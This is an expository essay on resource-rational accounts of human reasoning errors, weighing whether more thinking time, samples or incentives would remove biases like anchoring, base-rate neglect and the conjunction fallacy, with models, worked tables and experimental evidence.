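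In rational inattention, the defaults also depend on which options are available. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in 2015 that adding an option can make people choose an existing one more often. For example, someone deciding between staying at home and going for a walk might not bother to check the weather. If a museum offers free entry on rainy days, checking becomes worthwhile, and the person may find that it's sunny and go for the walk. If checking had taken no effort, they would have checked anyway, and the museum's offer would not have made them more likely to walk.

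### When cheaper thinking would bring coherence

Cheaper computation would remove an inconsistency only if five conditions hold.

For a resource-rational explanation to work, the error has to come from the cost of thinking. People short of time might respond too little to evidence, but in a 1975 experiment by Daniel Batson, some people moved in the wrong direction. Christians read a fake news article about newly discovered letters in which the New Testament's writers admitted that Jesus was not divine. Those who disbelieved the article kept their beliefs, and those who accepted it came to believe more strongly that Jesus was the Son of God. Eric Mandelbaum and colleagues raised this case against Lieder and Griffiths, who replied that other researchers had already published rational models of how contrary evidence can strengthen a belief. But the models Mandelbaum and colleagues discuss assume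 that people distrust the source, and these readers had accepted the article. There is little reason to think that more time with the article would have reversed the effect.

The person's method has to get closer to the right answer the longer they work on it. Some methods do, including the sampling methods in the next section. The 16-cent rule doesn't, because a person using it never looks at the less likely colors, however much time they have. Jeffrey Beck and colleagues argued in 2012 that random noise in neurons is too small to explain how variable and inaccurate human decisions are, and that the brain relies on approximations with systematic errors. People could switch to a better method once thinking took less time or effort, but they would have to discover it. In another commentary, Persaud and colleagues give the example of a child who learns a simple search strategy because their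 working memory is small. By the time it has grown, the strategy may be a habit, and it isn't clear what would prompt the child to look for a better one.

Extra computation can remove an error only if it is spent on that error. People may spend additional time or capacity on something else, and the opportunity-cost theory predicts that they will whenever something else is worth more. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that people's beliefs about subjects such as astronomy or philosophy can stay shallow and fragmented because few important decisions depend on them. A resource-rational mind would spend extra capacity on higher-stakes decisions first, so inconsistencies in these beliefs might be among the last it fixes.

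The person also needs one consistent set of goals. The equation takes the utility function $u$ as given, and more thinking can't maximize it if the person doesn't have one. Faster arithmetic would not have settled the dispute over Milwaukee's playground budget, for example. Harald Atmanspacher and colleagues make a similar point about someone buying a house for around $250,000. The buyer may know that $900,000 is too much without knowing how to weigh a difference of $800. If several houses differ slightly in price, size and location, the buyer may choose inconsistently because their preferences aren't precise enough to settle the choice.

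Finally, the task must not grow as fast as the budget. Comparing every pair among 10 options takes 45 comparisons, and among 100 options it takes 4,950. A person who can compare a hundred times as fast, and therefore considers ten times as many options, will have time for a smaller share of the comparisons.

### Whether the theory can fit anything

Critics object that researchers can choose the constraints to suit the data. In a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths, Dobromir Rahnev points out that a researcher who follows the five steps can try one mental limit after another until one makes the observed behavior optimal. People who give too little weight to stated probabilities, for example, might be deciding optimally with a badly distorted sense of probability, or deciding badly with a less distorted one, and both models could fit their choices. Christopher Bates and colleagues complain that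 researchers use a different limit for each topic, such as time for decisions and storage for memory, and propose a single limit on how much information the mind can carry. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus argue that if the whole structure of the brain counts as a constraint, the claim that people do the best they can becomes meaningless. They add that parachutists have forgotten to pull their ripcords, which does not seem like a good use of limited memory.

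Lieder and Griffiths reply that they use optimality as a method for finding hypotheses and do not claim that people are resource-rational. They agree with Rahnev that successful models can't prove this claim. They say mental limits are real and measurable, so researchers should measure them independently where possible and otherwise test a model on behavior it was not built to explain. They reject treating all limits as one kind because time and working memory are different. Against Davis and Marcus, they argue that a heuristic can be the best on average and still fail badly in particular cases.

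The last argument is valid, but it makes the theory harder to test, because we would have to know how the heuristic performs across all the situations it is meant for. An exchange about an illusion shows how easily researchers can build a model to fit a counterexample. People lifted a heavy box of 250 grams, then lifted it together with two 30-gram boxes, and reported that the heavy box felt heavier alone than all three did together. Mandelbaum and colleagues argued that no rational process could produce this result, since a group can't weigh less than one of its members. Lieder and Griffiths responded with a model in which people estimate volume and density separately, pull both estimates towards typical values, and multiply them. The model reproduces the illusion, but they built it after seeing the result. It would be much better evidence if it also predicted how the illusion changes with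 boxes of other sizes and weights.

Resource-rational models have passed some stricter tests and failed others. The model predicted the 16-cent rule before anyone had seen people use it. But Philip Holmes and Jonathan Cohen (2014) compared people with a model of the best trade-off between speed and accuracy in simple perceptual judgments, such as whether more dots are moving left or right, and found a mismatch. People gathered more evidence than was optimal under the model. They were thinking too much, whereas psychologists usually conclude that people err by thinking too little.

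The most direct measurements come from planning. *A resource-rational analysis of human planning*, by Callaway, Lieder and colleagues, used a task in which each step of people's planning could be observed. Lieder and Griffiths report that people in this line of research achieved about 86 percent of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time spent, and agreed with the optimal strategy about 55 percent of the time. For choices between bets, Lieder gives a similar figure of at most 88 percent. These percentages depend on the cost the researchers assign to each step. They also measure efficiency, not coherence, so a person who followed the 16-cent rule perfectly could score 100 percent and still reverse their choice when the screen changed.

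When we ask whether more thinking would help, the critics' objection matters most for the remaining 14 percent. Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022), in *Rational use of cognitive resources*, found that people planned broadly as their optimal model predicted, but with systematic deviations that might come from undiscovered mental limits. Relaxing those limits could remove the deviations, but it might not if people are simply using a poor method. To find out which is true, we have to change the limit and see whether the error changes, rather than add limits to the model until it fits. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) proposes such an experiment for AI, randomly varying the reasoning budget while keeping the model and the question fixed. If accuracy rises with the budget, the extra computation helps on average, even if some of the longer attempts still fail.

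## How to work out which errors shrink with more thinking

To interpret an experiment that changes how long people think, we need to predict how their errors should change, and that depends on how they think. Many resource-rational models assume that people draw samples. A sample is one imagined or remembered case, and each case is drawn as often as the person believes it is likely. A driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel on the way to the airport might picture the traffic on one morning and take whichever route is faster in that picture.

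### Choosing from a few samples

Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done*, worked out how many samples such a driver should draw. Suppose that everything the driver knows implies a 0.7 chance that the bridge is faster, and that this belief is correct. A driver who could use the whole belief at once would always take the bridge, and would be right 70 percent of the time. A driver who samples takes the route that wins in most of the imagined mornings. If $p$ is the chance that the likelier option is right, and $q$ is the chance that most samples favor it, then

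$$\text{accuracy} = qp + (1-q)(1-p)$$

With one sample, $q$ is 0.7 and accuracy is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. With three samples, $q$ is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784 and accuracy is 0.61.

More samples also take more time, which the driver could use for other decisions. The last two columns of the table show right answers per 1,000 units of time, where drawing one sample takes one unit and acting on the decision takes 10 or 100.

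| Samples | Picks the bridge | Is right | Chooses the same route twice | Right answers, acting takes 10 | Right answers, acting takes 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50.0 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 70% | 58% | 58% | **52.7** | 5.74 |
| 3 | 78% | 61% | 66% | 47.2 | 5.96 |
| 5 | 84% | 63% | 73% | 42.3 | 6.05 |
| 7 | 87% | 65% | 78% | 38.2 | **6.07** |
| 9 | 90% | 66% | 82% | 34.8 | 6.06 |
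| No limit | 100% | 70% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

One sample is best if acting takes 10 times as long as sampling, and seven are best if it takes 100 times as long. So if the driver could sample ten times as fast, they should go from one sample to seven, and the chance that they choose the same route on two identical mornings would rise from 58 to 78 percent. Their remaining inconsistency would still be easy to observe. If they also acted ten times as fast, the ratio would stay at 10 and they should still draw one sample.

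These numbers assume a driver who loses nothing by being wrong. If a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, five samples are best at a ratio of 10. But 0.7 is close to the probability at which extra samples help most. At 0.5 they don't help at all, and near 1 the first sample almost always gives the answer. Vul and colleagues therefore averaged over all probabilities, treating each as equally likely. When a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, they found that one sample is best at any ratio below 10. When a wrong answer loses nothing, the best number is zero or one at any ratio below 25, and always zero below 2. They guess a ratio near 10 is realistic for laboratory experiments, in which a trial lasts a few seconds and considering one possibility might take a few hundred milliseconds.

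A few samples are enough for a decent choice but not for an accurate belief. The mathematician Jacob Bernoulli calculated that someone would need more than 25,000 samples to be practically certain of estimating a probability to within 0.02. To choose, the driver only needs to know whether the probability is above or below one half.

People's guesses look like single samples. In a 2006 study by Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum, people guessed the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median guess was close to the best possible one, but individual guesses varied about as much as real baking times do, as if each person had thought of one cake. Michael Mozer and colleagues pointed out that each person might know about only a few cakes. More thinking would reduce the variation if people were drawing too few samples, but not if they had too little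 experience. Vul and colleagues favor sampling, partly because two guesses by the same person become less alike as more time passes between them. If the person's knowledge were the limit, the second guess should resemble the first however long they waited. But Vul and colleagues don't claim that people always use so few samples, and people seem to use many more when they judge how similar two things are.

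### Adjusting from an anchor

Drawing even one sample that accurately reflects everything a person believes can take a lot of calculation. Statisticians have the same problem, and often solve it by starting from an arbitrary value and changing it in small random steps until the starting point no longer matters. Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012), in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, proposed that people anchor because they use a method like this and stop early.

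Suppose someone has to estimate how long Mars takes to orbit the sun. They start from 365 days, the length of Earth's year, and consider a small random change, say to 375. If 375 seems more plausible, they adopt it. If it seems only half as plausible, they adopt it half the time and otherwise stay at 365. Then they consider another change. After enough steps, each number comes up in proportion to how plausible the person finds it, wherever they started.

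The average estimate starts off biased towards the anchor, and each step removes a share of the bias. If $M$ is the initial bias and $r$ is the share that survives each step, the bias after $t$ steps is at most $M r^t$. We can treat this limit as the actual bias, since it fell at about this rate in Lieder and colleagues' simulations. If each step costs as much as an error of size $c$, the person should choose $t$ to minimize

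$$c\,t + M r^t$$

The total is lowest when one more step would cost exactly as much as it gains, which is when $c = M r^t \ln(1/r)$. The bias that remains is then

$$M r^t = \frac{c}{\ln(1/r)}$$

Dividing $c$ by ten therefore divides the remaining bias by ten. The remaining bias also depends on $r$, which is close to 1 for hard questions. It is about 4.5 times $c$ at $r$ = 0.8 and about 49.5 times $c$ at $r$ = 0.98. The table applies this to someone whose anchor is 30 percentage points away from the estimate they would reach with unlimited time.

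| Cost of a step, c | Share surviving each step, r | Best number of steps | Remaining bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.8 | 11.6 | 2.2 points |
| 0.05 points | 0.8 | 21.9 | 0.22 points |
| 0.5 points | 0.98 | 9.5 | 24.7 points |
| 0.05 points | 0.98 | 123.5 | 2.5 points |

If thinking takes a tenth of the effort and someone uses the saving to take on the harder question, they end up with slightly more bias than before (2.5 points instead of 2.2). If thinking still took the original effort, they should hardly adjust at all on the harder question.

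A question can be hard in this sense just because the person knows little about it. If 30 percent and 40 percent seem about equally plausible, the person accepts steps in both directions, and the estimate wanders instead of moving steadily away from the anchor. Lieder and his colleagues used this in their later anchoring paper to explain why paying people for accuracy had no effect in the wheel of fortune experiment. People may have taken more steps when they were paid, but each step did very little to improve the estimate.

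In this model, if the anchor is $a$ and the person would settle on $x$ with unlimited time, the average estimate after $t$ steps is $r^t a + (1 - r^t)x$. The shift measure for anchoring is the gap between two groups' estimates divided by the gap between their anchors, so it equals $r^t$. The wheel experiment gave 0.36, which means people had moved 64 percent of the way from the anchor to an unanchored estimate of about 34 percent. They could have done this in four or five steps at $r$ = 0.8 or in 50 steps at $r$ = 0.98. One measurement can't distinguish these cases, although an extra minute of thinking would have very different benefits in each.

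The evidence that people adjust in this way is reasonable but not conclusive. The 2012 model had one fitted parameter, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with how far people adjusted on six questions. However, it assumed that people's beliefs were centered on the true answers. The later paper instead used estimates from people who had seen no anchor, and the correlation was 0.62 across 15 quantities with anchors chosen by the experimenter. The model also came close to the average size of the effect (53 percent against 48 percent), but this is weaker evidence because the researchers had fitted the step size and the cost of a step to the same data.

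In the formula, the initial bias $M$ does not affect the remaining bias, because someone who starts further away should take more steps. But experimenters have found that anchors further from the truth leave more bias. Lieder and his colleagues can explain this if people settle on a number of steps that works well on average across many questions, instead of choosing a number for each question.

Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack explain the effect differently. On their account, someone who considers whether African countries make up more than 65 percent of the United Nations thinks of facts that fit a high number, such as how big Africa is, and then estimates from those facts. Because this process involves no step-by-step adjustment from 65 percent, extra time helps only if the person uses it to look for facts that fit a lower number.

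### Giving extreme outcomes extra weight

The driver's possible mistakes are all equally bad. Drawing only a few samples is much more dangerous when an unlikely outcome would be catastrophic. In Russian roulette, one of the revolver's six chambers holds a bullet. Someone who decided by imagining a single round, with each outcome as likely to come to mind as it is to happen, would agree to play five times out of six. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu calculated in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources* that this person would need 51 samples to refuse 99.99 percent of the time. If a disaster had a one in a million chance of happening, the person would need almost 700,000 samples to have an even chance of thinking of it.

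Lieder and colleagues propose imagining outcomes in proportion to their probability multiplied by the size of their benefit or harm. If death is a billion times as bad as the thrill of the game is good, the player thinks of death first more than 99.99 percent of the time, so one sample is enough. To compensate for imagining extreme outcomes too often, the player weights each imagined outcome by one divided by the size of its benefit or harm.

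This correction works only with enough samples. Suppose a lottery ticket has a 10 percent chance of gaining €90 and otherwise loses €2. Probability times size is 9 for the win and 1.8 for the loss, so the buyer imagines winning 83 percent of the time. If they estimate the chance of winning from the weighted samples, the average estimate is:

| Samples | Average estimate of the chance of winning |
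|---|---|
| 1 | 83% |
| 2 | 70% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 20 | 15% |
| No limit | 10% |

With a single sample, the weight makes no difference because there is no other sample to weigh against. The resulting beliefs are also incoherent. If the prize fell from €90 to €18, the buyer's average estimate from one sample would fall from 83 to 50 percent, even though the chance of winning had not changed. More samples remove both the error and the inconsistency.

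Lieder and colleagues tested part of this by asking people how extreme various events were and how many American adults had experienced each one in 2015. Across 37 events, people tended to overestimate the more extreme ones by more, with a rank correlation of 0.46. They overestimated murders by a factor of about 159 and slightly underestimated headaches. This fits the model, but murders are also rarer than headaches and get more news coverage, and an earlier study linked overestimation to coverage. If people remember many murders because they read about them, and don't correct for this, recalling more cases will not bring their estimates down.

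In this model, error-incoherence can rise while bias and variance both fall. The squared bias is inversely proportional to the square of the number of samples, while the variance is inversely proportional to the number itself. If the two start out equal, taking ten times as many samples cuts the squared bias to a hundredth and the variance to a tenth, so error-incoherence rises from 50 to 91 percent.

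### Hedging probability estimates

People also make systematic errors when they estimate ordinary probabilities. They tend to avoid numbers near 0 and 100 percent, and they sometimes judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone (the conjunction fallacy). *The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) attributes both errors to a sensible precaution.

Their example is someone at a village fair who wonders whether they can knock a coconut off its stand. They imagine one throw, and it succeeds. Counting successes would give an estimate of 100 percent, which is far too confident after one imagined throw. It is safer to add some made-up cases to the count, $\beta$ successes and $\beta$ failures. With $\beta$ = 1, the estimate is (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or two thirds. If the person's underlying belief is $P$ and they draw $N$ samples, their average estimate is

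$$\frac{N}{N + 2\beta}\,P + \frac{\beta}{N + 2\beta}$$

This pulls every estimate towards one half, and the pull weakens as $N$ grows. It produces conjunction fallacies if people draw fewer samples for combined events, which is plausible because they have to check two things in each imagined case. Suppose someone's underlying beliefs give rain a 10 percent chance and rain with strong wind an 8 percent chance, and they draw ten samples for the first question and four for the second. With $\beta = 1$, their average answers are 17 percent for rain and 22 percent for rain with wind.

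Fintan Costello and Paul Watts have a rival explanation. In their model, people count remembered cases without hedging but misread each one with a fixed probability $d$, so that some rainy days count as dry and some dry days as rainy. The average estimate is $(1-2d)P + d$, which is also pulled towards one half. If $d$ equals $\beta/(N+2\beta)$, the two models give identical average estimates. But thinking longer, and so drawing more samples, reduces the pull only if hedging causes it, because extra samples don't make anyone read them more accurately.

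| Samples for rain, and for rain with wind | Bayesian sampler: rain | Bayesian sampler: rain with wind | Misreading model: rain | Misreading model: rain with wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 4 | 17% | 22% | 17% | 22% |
| 100 and 40 | 10.8% | 10.0% | 17% | 22% |
| No limit | 10% | 8% | 17% | 22% |

The two models fit the same errors but make opposite predictions about whether more computation would remove them. Zhu and colleagues tried to separate them using conditional probabilities, such as the chance that a day is frosty if it is icy, and their own model predicted people's average answers better. This does not settle whether the bias shrinks because, as they acknowledge, a version of the misreading model that handles conditional probabilities differently would make the same average predictions. To find out, an experimenter would have to vary how many samples people draw.

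In the Bayesian sampler, people could also reduce incoherence by changing the made-up cases they add to their samples, without drawing more samples. They add the same cases for every question, and these additions contradict one another. Someone who adds one case of rain with wind and one of rain without wind should add two cases of rain when asked about rain. If people adjusted the additions this way and drew equally many samples for each question, their average answers would be coherent at any number of samples. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people use one rule for every question because it often isn't clear whether a question is about one event or a combination. For example, a question about knocking down a coconut might or might not include leaving it in one piece.

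The wording of a question can also determine where sampling starts. People give higher estimates for the chance of death from "heart attack, cancer, and other natural causes", which names common examples, than for "natural causes" alone. Naming rare causes can lower their estimates. Zhu and colleagues explain this much as Lieder and colleagues explain anchoring, with sampling starting from the named examples. If they are right, the effect fades as people keep sampling. Zhu, Sundh and colleagues later built a model in which each sample depends on earlier ones, in *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (2023).

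### How fast errors shrink

Even errors that eventually vanish shrink at very different speeds. Cutting an anchoring bias to a tenth of its size takes about 10 more steps if $r$ is 0.8 and 114 more if it is 0.98. Cutting the Bayesian sampler's bias to a tenth takes roughly ten times as many samples, but cutting the typical scatter of an estimate to a tenth takes a hundred times as many, because scatter falls with the square root of the number of samples. An extra minute of thought might therefore nearly eliminate one inconsistency and leave another almost unchanged, although enough time would remove both.

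For the same reason, it is hard to tell from a short experiment whether an error will disappear. Suppose two wordings of a question produce answers that differ by 20 points after five seconds, 14 after ten and 11 after fifteen. The gap fell by 6 points and then by 3. If each further drop is half the last, the gap will level off at 8 points. But the same three numbers are very close to the kind of curve the Bayesian sampler produces, which keeps falling toward zero. The two curves are easy to tell apart only later, such as after a minute, when the gap would still be 8 points on the first but only about 3.5 on the second.

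### Errors that no number of samples removes

Taking more samples brings people's choices closer to what they already believe, which may be wrong. Suppose roadworks have cut the chance that the bridge is faster to 0.4, but the driver still believes it is 0.7. With one sample, the driver takes the bridge 70 percent of the time and is right 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 46 percent of the time. With unlimited samples, they always take the bridge and are right 40 percent of the time. More thinking makes this driver perfectly consistent but less accurate, because their prior belief was wrong.

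People also can't recover information they never stored. A shopper remembers two jars of coffee as costing "about €6", when one cost €5.80 and the other €6.20. In memory the two prices are the same, so each imagined comparison is as likely to favor one jar as the other. The shopper may name one as cheaper today and the other tomorrow, however long they think about it. Looking at the price tags again would show which is cheaper.

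Some methods cannot produce a coherent answer. The flat-hunter's rule about size and rent doesn't give an overall ranking of the flats, and imagining life in each one more vividly won't change that. If anything, applying the rule more carefully will make the flat-hunter's choices cycle more reliably.

A different kind of thinking can sometimes correct an error that more samples would not. Tversky and Kahneman asked people how many words in four pages of a novel had seven letters and ended in "-ing", and how many had seven letters with "n" in sixth place. People gave a higher number for "-ing", presumably because such words are easier to think of by their ending. But every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has "n" in sixth place, so the first number cannot be higher. Someone could search their memory for a long time without noticing this overlap, but once they notice it, they can correct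 the mistake in one step.

More samples can't settle conflicting goals either, because they only show what would happen. Someone torn between a beach holiday and a city tour could imagine both in perfect detail and still choose whichever fits the wish they happened to think of last.

The table sorts some common errors by these predictions. Where the models' predictions differ, we can't tell from measuring the error once whether more thinking would remove it.

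| Error | Prediction for more thinking | Where explanations disagree, or what would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing differently when asked again | Shrinks | Remains when the options seem equally good or stored information can't separate them |
| Anchoring on a number the person thought of | Shrinks, quickly if they know the subject | Little disagreement |
| Anchoring on a number someone else supplied | Disputed | Shrinks, perhaps slowly, if people adjust step by step; may remain if the number affects which facts come to mind |
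| Overestimating extreme events | Shrinks if people correct for imagining them too often | Remains if the memories themselves are unrepresentative, for example because of news coverage |
| Avoiding very high and very low probabilities | Disputed | Shrinks in the Bayesian sampler; remains in the misreading model |
| Conjunction fallacy | Disputed | Same disagreement, but noticing the logical overlap removes it immediately |
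| Ignoring how many engineers are in the pool | Remains if people judge only by resemblance | Shrinks if they start from resemblance and gradually take the pool into account |
| Overconfidence from never keeping score | Remains | People need a record of past predictions |
| Cycles produced by a fixed rule | Remains, and may become more regular | People need a different rule |
| Reversals caused by conflicting goals | Remains | People need to decide how to trade the goals off |

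## How to test the prediction in people

To test whether more thinking would remove an error, experimenters keep the question the same and change how hard it is to think or how much accuracy is rewarded. They can set a deadline, pay more for accuracy, make people remember a string of digits while they answer (psychologists call this mental load), or present the problem in a form that is easier to work with. A resource-rational model predicts that the error will shrink when people have more time or a greater reward for accuracy, and grow when they are rushed or distracted.

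The experimenter also has to check that people thought harder, usually by timing them. If a bonus changes neither the thinking time nor the error, the experiment doesn't show what longer thought would do. If people think longer and the error stays, either each extra step helps very little or their method doesn't lead to the right answer.

### Pricing time and accuracy in anchoring

The first anchoring evidence of this kind came from starting points that people supply themselves. Americans guessing the boiling point of water on Mount Everest often start from 212°F, the boiling point at sea level, and adjust down because the air pressure is lower. In *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006), the psychologists Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich argued that people stop too early in such cases because they settle for the first value that seems plausible. Lieder and his colleagues summarize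 this research as showing that people adjusted less under time pressure, under mental load and after drinking alcohol, and more when paid for accuracy. Payment had usually made no difference when the experimenter supplied the number. Epley and Gilovich concluded that people adjust step by step only from their own starting points.

Much of this evidence has not held up. One of the original experiments, with 48 participants, found that people adjusted more after a warning about anchoring. *Forewarning Does Not Increase Adjustment From Self-Generated Anchors* (Norris, 2019) reports three repetitions with about 200 people each. The warning slightly increased adjustment in one, decreased it in another and made no difference in the third. *Replicating Epley and Gilovich* (Röseler, Bögler and colleagues, 2022) reports three more replications, with 653 people in total. Anchoring itself was robust,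 but neither warnings nor mental load changed it, and people who enjoy thinking hard were no less prone to it. The null result for mental load is the hardest to reconcile with a resource-rational account, because load should make each step of adjustment harder. These replications did not vary payment.

*The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment* (Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson, 2010) offers a different reason why payment helps with some anchors and not others. People who start from 212°F know that the answer is lower, but someone who has just seen the wheel of fortune stop at 65 may not be sure which way to adjust. They might move down to 45, think harder because they are being paid, decide that 45 is too low, and go back up to 50, so the extra effort leaves them closer to the anchor. Simmons and his colleagues found that motivation increased adjustment from both kinds of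 anchor, but only when people knew which way to adjust.

The cleanest test of the model penalizes time and error separately. Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, had people predict when a commuter's bus would leave, given the timetable, the commuter's arrival time and ten earlier departures. Each prediction could earn up to 100 points, worth one cent. In some rounds people lost 30 points a second, so their points ran out in just over three seconds, and in some they lost 10 points for each unit of error. Everyone did rounds with neither penalty, each penalty alone, and both. The percentages measure how far people moved from their estimated starting point towards the true departure time.

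| Cost of time | Cost of error | Own starting point (24 people) | After a number from the experimenter (43 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| None | High | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| High | None | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| High | High | 42.5% | 32.0% |

As the model predicts, people adjusted most when errors were heavily penalized and time was not, and least in the opposite case. The changes between rows are better evidence than the percentages. Delays were partly random, so even a perfect forecaster would have scored below 100 percent.

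The second experiment supports the model's account of supplied anchors less well. Before each prediction, people said whether the bus would leave before or after a given time, which was three minutes after either the first or the second scheduled departure. In the researchers' example, the two buses are 20 minutes apart. If people had started from the supplied time and covered only 30 percent of the distance to the truth, their predictions should have differed by about 14 minutes between the two anchors, but they differed by two. People seem to have started mostly from some other value, perhaps a typical delay. The experiment shows that people think longer when doing so benefits them, but it doesn't show that a supplied number keeps their predictions close to it in the way the model describes.

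### A month's income for a correct answer

A cent per prediction is a small incentive, and economists have long suspected that biases would fade if enough money were at stake. *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 1,236 students in Nairobi. Each student first answered two questions on one bias for a flat fee, then two on a different bias. One of the second pair, chosen at random, paid a bonus of either $1.30 or $130 if answered correctly. The larger bonus was slightly more than the median student's monthly income.

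The questions covered four biases, two of them in both an abstract and a more intuitive form:

- **Quick wrong answers.** A bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Most people think of 10 shillings for the ball, but the answer is 5. A second puzzle about nurses has a similar trap.
- **Ignoring base rates.** One percent of women screened have breast cancer. The test detects 80 percent of cancers and wrongly flags 9.6 percent of healthy women. A woman with a positive result has a 7.8 percent chance of having cancer, but people usually give a much higher number. The intuitive version gives the same facts as counts of women, with a diagram.
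- **Testing a rule.** Four cards show 3, 8, green and brown, and the rule is that even numbers have green backs. The cards to turn over are 8 and brown. In the intuitive version, the student checks whether anyone in a bar is drinking under age.
- **Anchoring.** The last digit of the student's phone number determined whether the anchor was about 20 or about 80. The student then estimated, for example, how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter.

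Response times were almost identical with no bonus and with the small bonus. The large bonus raised them by 39 percent overall. The table compares the small and large bonuses.

| Task | Seconds per question, small bonus | Extra time, large bonus | Correct, small bonus | Change with large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick wrong answers | 157 | 35% | 38% | +9.9 points |
| Base rates, percentages | 303 | 47% | 11% | −2.7 points |
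| Base rates, counts | 369 | 52% | 25% | +7.5 points |
| Rule, colored cards | 175 | 30% | 19% | −4.8 points |
| Rule, drinking age | 106 | 28% | 59% | +2.8 points |
| Anchoring | 98 | 24% | Answers moved 0.49 per point of anchor | +0.02 |

Only the improvement on quick wrong answers was statistically significant. The samples were large enough to rule out gains of more than 4 points on the base-rate task stated in percentages and more than 3 points on the colored cards. Gains of 14 to 18 points remain possible on the intuitive versions of the tasks. The 68 economists and students who forecast the results had expected performance to rise by about a quarter with each increase in pay.

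Enke and colleagues conclude that their anchoring result rejects the resource-rational model, which predicts less anchoring when incentives are steeper. The model does fail here, though the failure is mainly in how long people thought. Suppose money is the only reason to be accurate. Multiplying the bonus by 100 should then divide the remaining pull of the anchor by 100, from 0.49 to about 0.005. Whatever share of the bias survives each step, this requires

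$$1 + \frac{\ln 100}{\ln(1/0.49)} \approx 7.5$$

times as many steps. The students took 24 percent longer. If all the extra time went into adjusting, 24 percent more steps would only have reduced the pull to 0.49^1.24, or about 0.41. The experiment can't exclude that, since its margin of error allows a fall to about 0.35. So it gives good evidence that a huge bonus doesn't produce the extra thinking the simple model calls for, and much weaker evidence that extra thinking would be useless.

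A defender of the model has two replies. First, the students probably also cared about being right for its own sake, since they worked as long for no bonus as for the small one. If so, the large bonus raised the value of accuracy by less than a hundredfold. Second, they earned a bonus only for estimates within two points of the truth, so a student who had little idea how far away Jupiter is would gain almost nothing by making a bad estimate less bad.

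The bus experiment may also have worked better because people learned what extra time was worth. They made 20 predictions in each condition and saw the correct departure time and their points after each one. The students in Nairobi answered two questions per bias and had no such practice.

### Why extra effort can fail

For base rates, the students did spend much more time, almost two and a half extra minutes on the version with percentages, but were no more accurate. Enke and colleagues suspect that they lacked "the right way of looking at the problem". Someone who believes the answer must be close to the test's 80 percent accuracy can spend those minutes rechecking that figure instead of taking the step that matters, which is to compare the women with cancer who test positive with all the women who test positive. Within each bonus level, an extra minute was associated with only about one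 more percentage point of correct answers. This correlation may understate the benefit of time, since people who are stuck also take longer.

Changing how the problems were presented raised success rates more than bonuses did. Across all bonus levels, the students solved 11 percent of the base-rate problems with percentages and 26 percent of those with counts. With counts, they could see that 8 women with cancer and 95 without it test positive, so the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer is 8 out of 103, or 7.8 percent. On the card task, the change from colors to drinking ages raised the success rate from 14 to 57 percent. The drinking-age version may prompt people to look for cheaters, which is a different way of thinking and not just one that takes less effort. Either way, the students had enough time and brainpower to find the answer, and many more of them found it when the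 problem was presented differently.

High stakes can also make people anxious. Enke and colleagues mention experiments by Dan Ariely and colleagues on choking under pressure, which offered large rewards in tests of creativity, memory and motor skill. If pressure reduces accuracy as much as the extra time improves it, a bonus has no overall effect even though thinking helps. Scores fell slightly on the two abstract tasks, which is consistent with pressure hurting performance, but chance could explain drops of that size. An experimenter could separate the two effects by giving people more time without raising the reward.

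People who feel sure of a wrong answer also have no reason to keep working on it. On a scale from 0 to 7, the students' average confidence was 6.2 for the quick wrong answers and 5.3 for base rates, and it hardly changed with the bonus.

Anchoring could have a similar cause. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) attributes part of the effect to people avoiding adjustments that feel too large. In one experiment, people adjusted less after considering whether the answer lay within a small distance of the anchor than after considering a larger distance. Considering a small distance presumably makes large adjustments feel extreme. If so, people stop adjusting because they have gone as far as seems reasonable, and making thinking less effortful wouldn't lead them to adjust further.

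### Risky choices without the risk

Errors are harder to define for choices between gambles. People typically value a 10 percent chance of $25 at more than its average payout of $2.50, and a 90 percent chance at less than $22.50. The pattern reverses for losses. Many economists treat these valuations as preferences, in which case there is no error for more thinking to correct. If people instead struggle to combine the prizes and probabilities, more thinking should help.

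Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tried to separate these explanations by removing the risk and keeping the arithmetic. He showed people sets of 100 boxes. In one example, 90 boxes held $25 each and 10 held nothing. In the lottery version, the computer opened one box at random and paid its contents. In the "mirror" version, it added up the contents of all the boxes and divided by 100, so this set always paid $22.50. A person's attitude to risk can't justify valuing the mirror at any other amount. Yet people overvalued and undervalued mirrors in the same pattern as lotteries, and about as strongly. Those who made the largest errors on mirrors also departed furthest from the average payout on lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of what looks like an attitude to risk is a mistake caused by complexity.

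The behavioral scientist Uri Simonsohn and three colleagues re-analyzed the data, and Simonsohn described the results on the blog Data Colada. They found that 75 percent of the participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Later, 21 percent valued a smaller chance of $25 above a larger one, compared with about 3 percent in earlier studies. Among the quarter who made no comprehension errors, the median valuation of the mirrors was correct, but the median valuation of the lotteries still showed the usual pattern.

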